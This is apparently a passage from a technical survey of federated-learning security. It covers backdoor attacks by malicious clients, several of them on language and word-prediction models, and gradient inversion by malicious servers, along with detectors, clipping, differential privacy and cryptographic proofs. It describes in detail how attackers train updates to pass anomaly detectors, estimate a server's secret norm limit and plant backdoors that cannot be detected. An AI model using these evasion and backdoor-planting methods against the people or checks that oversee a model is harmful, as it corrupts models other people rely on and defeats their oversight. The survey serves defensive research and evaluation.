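Distance-based checks can also exclude honest clients who hold rare data. Krum chooses the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues gave pictures of Southwest Airlines planes to the attacker and to ten honest clients, and Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, occasionally accepted an honest client with these pictures, but only when several such clients took part in the same round.

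In a further test, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled pictures of another airline's planes. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the global model did poorly on that airline's planes.

### Training an update to look normal

An attacker who knows how the server checks updates can train its model to pass. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their method constrain-and-scale. The malicious client minimises

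L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano.

L_class is the ordinary classification loss on a mixture of correct and backdoored examples. L_ano measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

Suppose the detector measures distance from the global model, and the client can choose between model A, with a classification loss of 0.1 and a distance of 5, and model B, with a loss of 0.3 and a distance of 1. With α = 1, the client ignores the detector and chooses A. With α = 0.9, A scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 and B scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, so the client chooses B, which has a somewhat weaker backdoor but looks much more normal to the detector. The client stops training when the loss on its backdoored examples is low enough, then scales up the update as in model replacement.

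To pass the check that compares local models with the global model G, the attackers set the penalty L_ano to 1 − cos(L, G), where L is the malicious local model. At the same similarity to G, training with this penalty gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than training without it and scaling the update by a smaller factor.

If the server looks only at the length of updates, a simpler method works better. The client trains without the penalty and then scales its update up to the longest length S that the server accepts, so that

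γ = S / ‖X − G‖.

If the unscaled update X − G has length 0.6 and S is 15, then the scaling factor γ is 25. If full replacement needs a factor of 100, four malicious clients in the same round can each send a quarter of the total. In the word-prediction experiment, five malicious clients among 100 kept their updates within the normal range and reached an ASR of 50%.

The attacker can estimate S, the server's limit on update length, even if the server keeps it secret. It can have one of its clients send longer and longer updates until the server bans that client. It can also train several ordinary models and measure the length of their updates, because the server has to set S high enough to avoid rejecting most honest clients. Only 5% of honest updates were longer than one estimate made this way.

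The choice of backdoor also affects how much the update stands out, and the least conspicuous backdoors pair an unusual trigger with a common answer. With γ = 80, the update that taught the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" raised the length to 89.5, and the more common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" lowered it to 26.7.

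These experiments assume that the attacker knows the detector. A server that kept its method secret, or changed it between rounds, would force the attacker to guess L_ano. The team also chose which detectors to evade, so its results do not show how well detectors designed for federated learning would do.

### Six detectors on CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues later tested six detectors that look for malicious updates before the server averages them. They used the same attack settings as in their comparison of attacks, and the detectors could see every update. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. Both measures cover only rounds with at least one malicious client.

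The table shows results for a fixed pixel pattern and for two attacks that optimise the trigger, A3FL and IBA. The ASR is again the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Detector | Fixed pattern: precision / recall | ASR | A3FL: precision / recall | ASR | IBA: precision / recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2% | – | 96.9% | – | 100% |
| FLAME | 4.1% / 11.5% | 84.2% | 3.9% / 10.3% | 99.6% | 4.1% / 11.1% | 100% |
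| DeepSight | 6.7% / 10.4% | 68.2% | 1.3% / 2.7% | 96.9% | 1.2% / 1.2% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% / 36.2% | 39.0% | 24.4% / 36.3% | 93.8% | 21.8% / 35.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 12.2% | 84.5% / 84.5% | 60.5% | 81.8% / 81.8% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% / 66.6% | 81.6% | 12.9% / 93.5% | 17.2% | 13.5% / 99.3% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% / 20.0% | 51.9% | 40.0% / 20.0% | 93.5% | 40.0% / 20.0% | 100% |

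With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients per round, about 15% of the updates are malicious in rounds that have any, so a detector that flagged clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1% against the fixed pattern, which means about 96 of every 100 clients it flagged were honest. The ASR was higher with FLAME than without a detector, perhaps because removing honest clients gave the attackers a larger share of the average. Some of the difference may instead come from the 300 extra rounds of training that each defence had before the attack.

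BackdoorIndicator's high recall is less meaningful than it seems. Against IBA, it had a recall of 99.3% and a precision of 13.5%, while a detector that flagged every client would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. FLDetector had exactly the same precision and recall against all five attacks in the study, which suggests that its decisions did not depend on what the attackers did.

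Multi-Krum did much better, but the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. It removed exactly that many updates, so its precision and recall are always equal. For example, if a round has two attackers and Multi-Krum removes one of them and one honest client, both figures are 50%.

In Dao and colleagues' table, Multi-Krum's recall was 83.0% against the fixed pattern, 84.5% against A3FL and 81.8% against IBA. These figures do not support their claim that precision and recall drop to near-random or ineffective levels against optimised triggers, even for Multi-Krum. BackdoorIndicator's recall was higher against the optimised triggers than against the fixed pattern, and it held A3FL to an attack success rate of 17.2%.

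Multi-Krum caught most of IBA's updates, but the attack still succeeded, probably in part because the defense missed 18% of them. With about one malicious update per round for 300 rounds, that leaves roughly 55 poisoned updates in the model. The other reason is that optimised triggers partly work without any poisoning. A3FL's ASR of 60.5% under Multi-Krum is close to the 60% that such triggers can reach on a clean model, so the updates that got past Multi-Krum may have added little.

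### Checking the finished model

A defender who cannot identify the malicious updates might instead examine the global model for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues proved two results about how hard such a backdoor is to detect.

The first assumes that the defender knows the correct answer g to every input and wants to know whether a ReLU network f ever deviates from it. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a logical formula. A ReLU network can imitate such a formula, giving a non-zero output only where the formula is true. If g is always zero, the network deviates from g on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a general method for finding backdoors would also solve 3-SAT.

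This worst-case result shows that some networks are intractable to check, but it does not show that a typical image classifier is. Its definition of a backdoor also includes every deviation from g, even ordinary mistakes, and real defenders do not know g.

The second result concerns searches that follow the model's gradient. It assumes that each input value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and constructs a network that is wrong only in a tiny region. Outside that region the network's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and cannot guide the search to it.

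The published proof sketch mistakenly places the region where the average input value is at least 1/2, which is true of half of all inputs. Moving the boundary to 3/4 fixes the argument, because the probability of an average that high is at most e^(−n/8) for n input values, or about 10⁻⁴³ for a small picture with 784 pixels. The proof's assumption that inputs are uniform noise is harder to fix. Real photographs are nothing like uniform noise, so a defender who searched among realistic pictures might do better than the result suggests.

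### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can deliberately build a backdoor that nobody can find. The worst-case result leaves this question open. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

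"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It proves that such backdoors exist under two kinds of access to the model, black-box and white-box.

An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from a defender who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

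The proof covers only two simple kinds of model when the defender can inspect every weight and all the training data. These are random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, both of which start training from random weights. The attacker uses the correct data and the prescribed training algorithm, but chooses starting weights that look random and contain a hidden pattern. The attacker can then use this pattern to flip the model's answer by changing the input slightly. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, related to lattices for random Fourier features and to finding hidden groups in random graphs for ReLU networks.

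Neither construction fits a malicious client well. The proofs assume that the attacker trains the whole model, but a client normally does not choose the starting weights, and honest clients keep changing the model afterwards. The signature backdoor can be built to survive this further training, but Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the weight-based ones can. A malicious server, or a company that supplies the initial model, is closer to the attacker that the proofs assume.

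The same team doubted that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since proved a limit on how well poisoned data can hide a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and plants it by training on 1,000 examples labelled by that rule. A defender with the model and 1,000 labelled examples of its own can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the defender fails, but so does the attacker, because the attacker's model can't learn the rule either.

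Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text. Both did no better than chance when the secret was a key that made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

The proof also covers an attacker that runs the training itself, as a malicious client does, provided the secret rule affects the training only through the labels. The limit does not apply to an attacker that writes the rule directly into the weights. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a federated server will rarely have before someone uses the backdoor. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor.

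### What clients can check

In gradient inversion, the client would have to detect the attack, but it cannot detect a server that only analyses the updates it receives. For example, the passive attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi works on an ordinary, randomly initialised network, so inspecting the model would reveal nothing wrong.

Attacks by a malicious server are easier to notice. Guo and colleagues conclude that clients can easily detect altered layers or parameters, and advise clients to check each model when they receive it. Their experiments measured how well such attacks reconstruct data, not how often clients would notice them, and they relied on earlier work for their conclusion about detectability.

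*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) examined how detectable these attacks are. To recover images from a fully connected layer in a convolutional network, the server has to either add a layer at the front, which is obvious, or use pass-through filters. These filters change 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18, and a client can find them by searching for filters with a single non-zero entry, which ordinary training does not produce.

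Other attacks, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, make one example's gradient much larger than the rest. To catch them, the client can compute the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR) before it sends anything. For each layer, it divides the length of the largest single-example gradient by the sum of the lengths of the others, and then takes the highest value over all layers:

D-SNR = max over W of [ max_i ‖g_i(W)‖ / (Σ_i ‖g_i(W)‖ − max_i ‖g_i(W)‖) ].

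Here g_i(W) is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the weights W of one layer. If four examples have gradients of length 2 in some layer, the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. If the lengths are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 8/2, or 4, and the batch gradient comes mostly from the first example.

In tests, an attack of this kind succeeded only when the D-SNR was unusually high. Weakening the alteration brought the D-SNR back into the normal range, but then the attack failed. An unaltered network can also have a high D-SNR, for example when it has overfitted. The client should still skip the round in that case, because the gradient would expose one of its examples even if the server meant no harm.

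### Disguised alterations

Garov and colleagues then designed an attack, SEER, to pass these checks. They argue that earlier attacks were detectable because the server used only information in the gradient, which the client can also examine. SEER gives the server a secret that the client lacks, much like the key to an undetectable backdoor.

The server trains a secret decoder together with the shared model on data similar to the clients'. It first chooses a property that usually only one picture in a batch has, such as being the darkest. One part of the decoder learns to remove the contributions of all other pictures from the batch gradient, and another part learns to turn what remains into an image. The shared model learns to produce gradients that the decoder can use. Ordinary training sets all the weights, so the shared model contains no hand-made filters, and its D-SNR was in the same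 range as honest networks'.

A fixed brightness threshold would single out exactly one image in only about 37% of large batches. SEER does better by using batch normalisation, which makes the calculation for each image depend on the rest of the batch, so the model can respond to the darkest image in that batch. It singled out one image in more than 90% of batches, for batch sizes up to 512, but in about 37% with secure aggregation. SEER recovers only one image at a time, but it can do so after a single round.

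Two later detectors target such trained alterations. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical test that a client runs on the model's parameters before training, and reports that it flags even subtle changes made by learning-based attacks. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) look for improbable patterns in the weights and for abnormal loss and gradient behaviour during training. They report that clients can detect the newer, supposedly stealthy attacks without any change to the protocol. A server that knows a detector's test could add a penalty for failing it when training the altered model, as malicious clients do in constrain-and-scale.

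An attack can also change fewer parameters. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say that models altered by earlier attacks are often easy to detect. Their own attack can work by changing only the first layer's biases, so no layer is out of place and no filter has a single non-zero entry.

They did not test whether clients would notice, but a client might detect the attack simply by counting how many of its images activate each neuron. Many of the altered neurons fire for only two images in a batch, while neurons in an ordinary network usually fire for a large part of it.

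All of these checks depend on software the client can trust. On phones, the company that runs the server often also writes the app that does the training, and a dishonest company could leave them out.

### Where data poisoning is the harder one to detect

Some backdoor and inversion attacks are easier to detect than careful data poisoning, most clearly a single-shot attack that scales its update a hundredfold. In tests by Dao and colleagues, limiting the length of updates cut the success rate of such an attack to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on handwritten characters. On CIFAR-10, the same limit lowered the success rate of a fixed pattern planted over many rounds only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

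A server that adds a layer to the model is also easy to catch, because a client can compare the layers with those it expected. Guo and colleagues point out that the added layer also makes the download larger.

But data poisoning can also be subtle. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, a model with 91% accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an attack that lowers accuracy by half a point is hard to distinguish from chance. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor without the attacker manipulating the update. The fixed-pattern attack in the detector tests worked this way, and five of the six detectors left its attack success rate between 39% and 84%. Dao and colleagues argue that defences based on medians and trimmed averages are weak because the small share of poisoned examples changes the update only slightly.

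Wang and colleagues tested edge-case backdoors planted through data alone. On images, Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected the poisoned updates, which tended to have large norms, but a norm limit and a median-based average let the backdoor through. On tweets, only Krum of these four defenses stopped the poisoned updates.

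## Defences, and the conflict between privacy and integrity

A server can limit how far any single update moves the global model even if it cannot identify which updates are malicious. Most defences of this kind require access to each client's update, which a curious server also needs to reconstruct the client's data.

### Clipping updates to an honest size

Norm clipping, the first step of differentially private training, also works as a defence on its own. In the model-replacement example, the malicious client scaled a change of 0.30 up to 30. If the server clips it back to 0.30, the parameter moves by only 0.003 in that round. The attacker then has to take part in many rounds, while honest clients keep pulling the parameter back.

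In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested clipping on their handwritten digits, with one attacker in every round. They assumed the attacker knows the limit on an update's length and trains a backdoored model whose update stays within it even after scaling. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to every parameter at the limit of 5 weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. They call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is far smaller than a useful privacy guarantee requires.

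Later work found attacks that stay within the clipping limit. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a backdoor that changes only the embeddings of rare words in a language model. Under the tightest limit that left ordinary accuracy intact, the backdoor ended up almost as strong as without clipping. It still worked about 75% of the time with enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) scaled malicious updates to exactly the server's limit. With one malicious client among 20, the attack reached an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10.

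### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation replaces the average itself. Suppose five clients return changes of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 30 for one parameter. The average is 6, which the last client determines almost alone. Four common rules work differently:

- The median takes the middle value for each parameter, here 0.1.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.07.
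- Krum keeps only the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
- The robust learning rate moves a parameter in the opposite direction when too few clients agree on whether it should rise or fall.

Dao and colleagues tested these rules in BackFed with 10% malicious clients. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10. In the first column of results, all malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled their updates. In the other columns, the server picked clients at random for 300 rounds and the malicious ones did not scale their updates.

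| Rule | Scaled updates in one round | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0% | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 0% | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stop scaled updates because those updates are extreme. Krum fails because the scaled updates are closer to one another than to the honest ones, so it tends to choose one of them. Over many rounds the ranking reverses, because unscaled malicious updates differ little from honest ones. The ASR was higher under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, although the defences' extra training before the attack may again account for part of the difference. The fixed-pattern backdoor faded sooner under the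 defences, however, with a lifespan of 20 rounds under the trimmed mean and 6 under the median, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

The figures for the robust learning rate are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack and hide large swings in ASR. The ASR reached 100% in at least one round of each of the five attacks that Dao and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, so clients would have received a fully backdoored model. Krum's success depended on the data. On handwritten characters it held the ASR of the fixed-pattern attack to 0.2%, but the edge-case attack reached 96.5%, compared with 91.6% under plain averaging.

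### A guarantee against small triggers

Such tests cover only the attacks that someone has run. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, proved a guarantee that holds for every trigger up to a certain size. After each round, the server clips the global model as a whole, instead of the individual updates, and adds noise to it. After training, it makes 1,000 copies of the model with fresh noise and lets them vote on each input. Let v₁ be the share of votes for the winning class and v₂ the share for the runner-up. The vote has the same result as it would have had without the attack if the trigger changes each poisoned example by less than

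RAD = √[ −log(1 − (√v₁ − √v₂)²) · σ² / (2RL² · Σ (p_i γ_i τ_i η_i q_i)² · Π (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)) ].

σ is the noise level, ρ is the limit on the norm of the model's parameters, and R is the number of malicious clients. Malicious client i has weight p_i in the average and scales its update by γ_i. It takes τ_i local steps with learning rate η_i and poisons a share q_i of its examples. L limits how fast the gradient can change when a training example changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the product runs over the rounds after the attack.

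A clear vote allows a much larger trigger. The logarithmic term is 0.316 with vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, but only 0.0056 with shares of 0.5 and 0.4, which makes the radius 7.5 times smaller. Clean rounds after the attack also enlarge the radius, but only if the noise is large relative to ρ. At ρ/σ = 2, each round multiplies the product by 0.954, so 100 rounds enlarge the radius about tenfold. At ρ/σ = 10, the factor is so close to 1 that 100 rounds have no measurable effect.

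The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks, and Xie and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regression. The proof also assumes that all malicious clients attack in the same single round. The value of L in the experiments assumes that the poisoned example keeps its label, whereas a typical backdoor attacker changes the label too. The radius depends on quantities that only the attacker knows. If every malicious client doubles γ, the radius halves, and the server cannot detect this.

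### Combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work best when δ is large, while backdoor removal works best when it is small. In their removal method, the server fine-tunes the global model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, and clips the gradients to keep the fine-tuning stable.

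An attacker can avoid either defence on its own by choosing δ. Suppose a filter catches every update with δ above 10, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 6. The attacker can still succeed with a δ between 6 and 10. If fine-tuning removed every backdoor with δ below 12, there would be no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap. They support the conjecture with experiments and informal arguments for the underlying propositions, but do not prove that such a pair exists.

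Their experiments used an unusually strong attacker, which knows the aggregation rule and sees all honest updates before sending its own. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, a single malicious client defeated Krum (an ASR of 97%) and fine-tuning alone (87%). FLAME, a detector that also clips updates and adds noise, failed against two malicious clients. Combining fine-tuning with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics (a detector that scores updates by several distances) gave ASRs of 14%, 27% and 36% respectively with eight malicious clients. They count an ASR below 50% as a successful defence. Ordinary accuracy fell from about 84% to between 75% and 80%. All three combinations also withstood the attack on non-IID data.

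Two other combinations failed, clipping with fine-tuning against four malicious clients and a median-based rule with fine-tuning against two. The team reused the attacks on the filters rather than designing one for the combined defences, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter with fine-tuning. That argument relies on the assumption that δ alone decides whether a backdoor survives. The tests did not include A3FL or IBA, whose triggers partly exploit weaknesses of unpoisoned models, and fine-tuning on clean images may leave such weaknesses in place.

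### What secure aggregation hides

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all compare individual updates, and clipping an update also requires the server to see it. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, so it hides a malicious client from these defences just as it hides an honest client from a curious server. In the masking example, the server learns that three clients' numbers add up to 10, but not whether they were 2, 5 and 3 or 0, 0 and 10. Defences that act only on the global model, such as CRFL's clipping and noise or fine-tuning on clean data, still work.

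Secure aggregation also leaves the sum exposed. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that, even if clients encrypt their gradients, an honest-but-curious server can run gradient inversion on the sum, and a curious client can do so on the model it receives back. Secure aggregation protects records by combining them into a larger batch, which is harder to invert. If 100 phones each train on 32 pictures, the sum covers 3,200, far more than image attacks on unaltered models have handled. If three hospitals each train on 16 records, it covers only 48. Secure aggregation also hides which client a recovered record came from.

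### Proofs about hidden updates

Clients can prove that an update is within bounds without revealing it, as Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019. *RoFL* (2021) implemented this idea in a working system. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), each client first sends commitments, which are numbers that fix its values without disclosing them. A commitment to the value w is g^w · h^r, where r is a random number and g and h are public.

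Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them. With g = 2 and h = 3, a commitment to 5 with r = 1 is 2⁵ · 3 = 96, and one to 2 with r = 4 is 2² · 3⁴ = 324. Their product, 31,104, equals 2⁷ · 3⁵, which is a commitment to 7 with r = 5. The server can therefore check the sum without opening any individual commitment. In this toy version anyone can recover the exponents by factoring, so the real protocol uses a group where finding them is intractable.

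Each client adds a zero-knowledge proof to the server that its committed values respect the length limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the values. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, whose size grows logarithmically with the number of values, while the time to create and check them grows linearly.

*EIFFeL* (2021) is more general because it can enforce arbitrary integrity checks on hidden updates and exclude any updates that fail. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as a federation without attackers, taking 2.4 seconds per round.

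ACORN adds such proofs to the secure aggregation protocol SecAgg+. According to *Armadillo* (2025), the variant ACORN-detect lets the server detect a cheating client but does not guarantee that the round produces a result. A malicious client could therefore spoil the rounds it joins. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating the overhead of secure aggregation protocols, implements ACORN without the proofs, so its measurements do not include the proofs' overhead.

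A proof that an update is short gives the server only the protection of clipping. *RoFL* reports that length limits greatly reduce the range of possible attacks but have limited effect on attacks that exploit the model's capacity to memorise, which include edge-case backdoors. In BackFed's results, clipping likewise stopped attacks that scaled their updates but barely slowed those that did not. Krum and the median are harder to combine with secure aggregation because they compare clients' updates, and a client cannot prove on its own that its update resembles the others.

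### Sending clients different models

A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the normal model to one target and altered models to everyone else. The altered models force the other clients to compute gradients of zero. In a ReLU network, the server can do this by keeping neurons inactive for every input.

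If B and C in the masking example return 0 instead of 5 and 3, the protocol correctly reports a sum of 2, which is A's value. This works with any number of other clients, as long as they all return 0. The same paper describes a less conspicuous version, which uses only the gradients of a tiny subset of parameters, such as two out of millions. The server alters the target's model so that these gradients are non-zero only if the target's batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. It makes the same gradients zero for every other client, so the sum shows whether the target's batch has that property.

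*LOKI* (2023) extends this idea to many clients at once. The server modifies the model it sends to each target so that different clients' images affect different parameters of the sum. In one round of FedAvg, the attack recovered 76 to 86% of all images and could trace each one to its owner, even with secure aggregation and hundreds of clients. The server handles more clients by adding convolutional kernels, which makes the model larger.

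Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend that clients check that they all received the same model. For example, each client could sign a short fingerprint of its model with the key it already registered for secure aggregation, and the clients could then compare fingerprints. This would expose both attacks, but it would not stop a server from sending everyone the same altered model, such as one with the trap weights or staggered biases described earlier.

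### Poisoning the model so that it leaks more

Malicious clients can also make other clients' updates leak private data. *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients train a model that does badly on one class and well on all others, then push the global model towards it. When an honest client trains on a picture of that class, the poisoned model makes a large error, so the picture's gradient is much larger than the rest. If 31 pictures in a batch have gradients of length 0.1 and one has a gradient of length 20, the 31 together can contribute at most 3.1 to the sum. The attacker subtracts successive global models, as any curious client can, and runs ordinary gradient matching on the difference.

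To pass the server's filters, the malicious clients send

γ · u/‖u‖ + β · b,

where u is the change that would replace the model and b is an average of updates from honest training on their own data. They tune γ and β so that the result lies close to the previous round's average update. In the tests, about 20% of 10 to 50 clients were malicious. The attack recovered recognisable, sometimes noisy pictures despite four robust aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum. Without such rules it recovered pictures from batches of 32 on CIFAR-100, where earlier attacks run by a client returned noise.

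Secure aggregation would not prevent this attack and would also hide the malicious updates. However, the attack is easier to detect than a backdoor. It works only once the model has nearly converged, and the global model then fails on an entire class, which a server with even a small test set would notice.

### Differential privacy against both attacks

User-level differential privacy limits both attacks because it bounds the effect of anything one client sends, whether or not that client is honest. Suppose a model trained without the attacker would show some behaviour with a probability of 1%. Ignoring the small allowance δ, one malicious client can raise this to at most e^ε times 1%, or 2.7% at ε = 1. With k malicious clients the factor is e^(kε). For five clients at ε = 1 the bound is 148%, which is above 100% and so does not limit the probability.

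Experiments also show that DP helps most against small numbers of attackers. On word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise did not stop a backdoor when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 of 1,000). Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compared defences against three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Clipping alone left ASRs of 60 to 70%. Local DP, in which each client adds the noise itself, left ASRs of 43 to 55% at ε = 1.7. In another test, local DP at ε = 3 gave much lower accuracy on the main task than clipping with weak noise.

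The definition of DP limits how often any gradient inversion method can succeed. If an attacker could guess a client's secret with probability p without that client's data, seeing the noisy result raises the probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. For a four-digit PIN, p is 0.01%, and the limit is 0.03% at ε = 1, 0.55% at ε = 4 and 30% at ε = 8. The chance of guessing a photograph is negligible, so the limit for a faithful copy stays close to δ even at ε = 8. DP protects much less when the secret is easy to guess. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a client took part could be right up to 98% of the time at ε = 4.

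These limits hold against a curious server only if the clients add the noise. If each client added a small share of the noise under secure aggregation, this would also weaken the attack of Pasquini and colleagues, because clients with zero gradients would still send their shares.

DP can reduce accuracy severely. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients. Without protection, the network was 70% accurate, and the attack of Geiping and colleagues reconstructed single images with a PSNR of 16.2 dB. DP at ε = 4 lowered the PSNR to 7.9 dB, making the reconstructions useless to an attacker, but accuracy fell to 29%. With two methods that apply DP to only part of the model, accuracy was 51% and 52%.

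Weaker noise reduces accuracy less and can still stop known attacks. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) measured reconstructions by SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They used a ResNet-18 with Sigmoid activations, which favours the attacker. Without a defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%, and CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative model, reached an SSIM of 0.99. A little noise lowered accuracy to 87.1% and CI-Net's SSIM to 0.94. Four times as much noise lowered them to 85.1% and 0.29. These results don't establish a privacy guarantee at a particular ε, and a stronger attack might do better.

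Ren and Zhang also proved a lower bound on reconstruction error that grows with the noise and with the square root of the number of parameters, and does not depend on ε. The bound applies only to an attacker who finds an input whose gradient exactly equals the noisy gradient. The gradient of a picture with 3,072 values cannot match arbitrary noise across millions of parameters, so a real attacker looks for the closest match, and much of the noise averages out.

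### Newer defences against gradient inversion

Several defences try to avoid the drawbacks of DP. An early one, pruning, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Huang and colleagues warned in 2021 that the recommendation to prune 70% of entries came from tests against weak attacks. Ren and Zhang later found that the CI-Net attack still reached an SSIM of 0.85 when clients pruned 90% of entries.

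Their own method, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so a training step still moves in a direction that reduces the loss. The client chooses the cosine between the true and the noisy gradient. A cosine of 0.2 makes the noise 4.9 times as long as the gradient. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3%, and the SSIM of CI-Net's reconstructions fell to 0.24. On chest X-rays, a cosine of 0.1 reduced the SSIM from 0.95 to 0.06 and accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3%.

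Ren and Zhang state that NODE gives the same DP guarantee as ordinary noise, under an assumption about gradient lengths. This cannot be right for a single update that the server sees. The noise is at right angles to the gradient, so the dot product of the noisy update and the true gradient always equals the square of the gradient's length. For example, adding noise of (−19.6, 14.7) to the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, gives (−16.6, 18.7). The dot product of this vector and the true gradient is −16.6 · 3 + 18.7 · 4 = 25. A wrong guess of (4, 3) gives −10.3, although its squared length is also 25. An attacker can thus confirm a correct guess of the client's data almost with certainty, which DP is meant to prevent. The five attacks in the tests did not use this relation.

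Noise of this size also makes filtering harder because honest updates then point in nearly random directions, so a server that compares directions has little chance of detecting a malicious update.

Guo and colleagues instead change what clients share. In their method, HyperFL++, each client keeps a private list of numbers, and a second network, the hypernetwork, turns this list into the parameters of the image model's feature layers. The client also keeps the final classifier private and sends the server only its updated hypernetwork. The server therefore lacks the list and the classifier, both of which it needs to compute the gradient that a guessed picture would produce.

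On CIFAR-10, images reconstructed by the attack of Geiping and colleagues had a PSNR of 8.3 dB, about as low as with DP. Accuracy was higher than with FedAvg in most tests, but each client ends up with a model fitted to its own data, which is an advantage when the data are non-IID. The defence has no formal guarantee and relies on an argument that the search would be too hard. The reconstruction test used only this attack.

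## What the published attacks assume about the attacker

Whether a federation needs the defences described above depends on how closely its likely attackers resemble those in the experiments. The table shows what researchers gave the attacker in the main backdoor and gradient inversion attacks. Every malicious client also knows the global model, because the server sends it.

| Attack | Position | Controls | Knows | Share of clients, or batch size | Participation, or local steps |
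|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Client | Data, training, update | Roughly n/η | 1 of 100 clients | One round, near convergence |
| Explicit boosting (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Client | Data, training, update | Its weight in the average | 1 of 10 clients | Every round |
| Neurotoxin (Zhang and colleagues) | Client | Data, training | The previous round's combined update | 1 of the 10 clients in a round | Every round of the attack |
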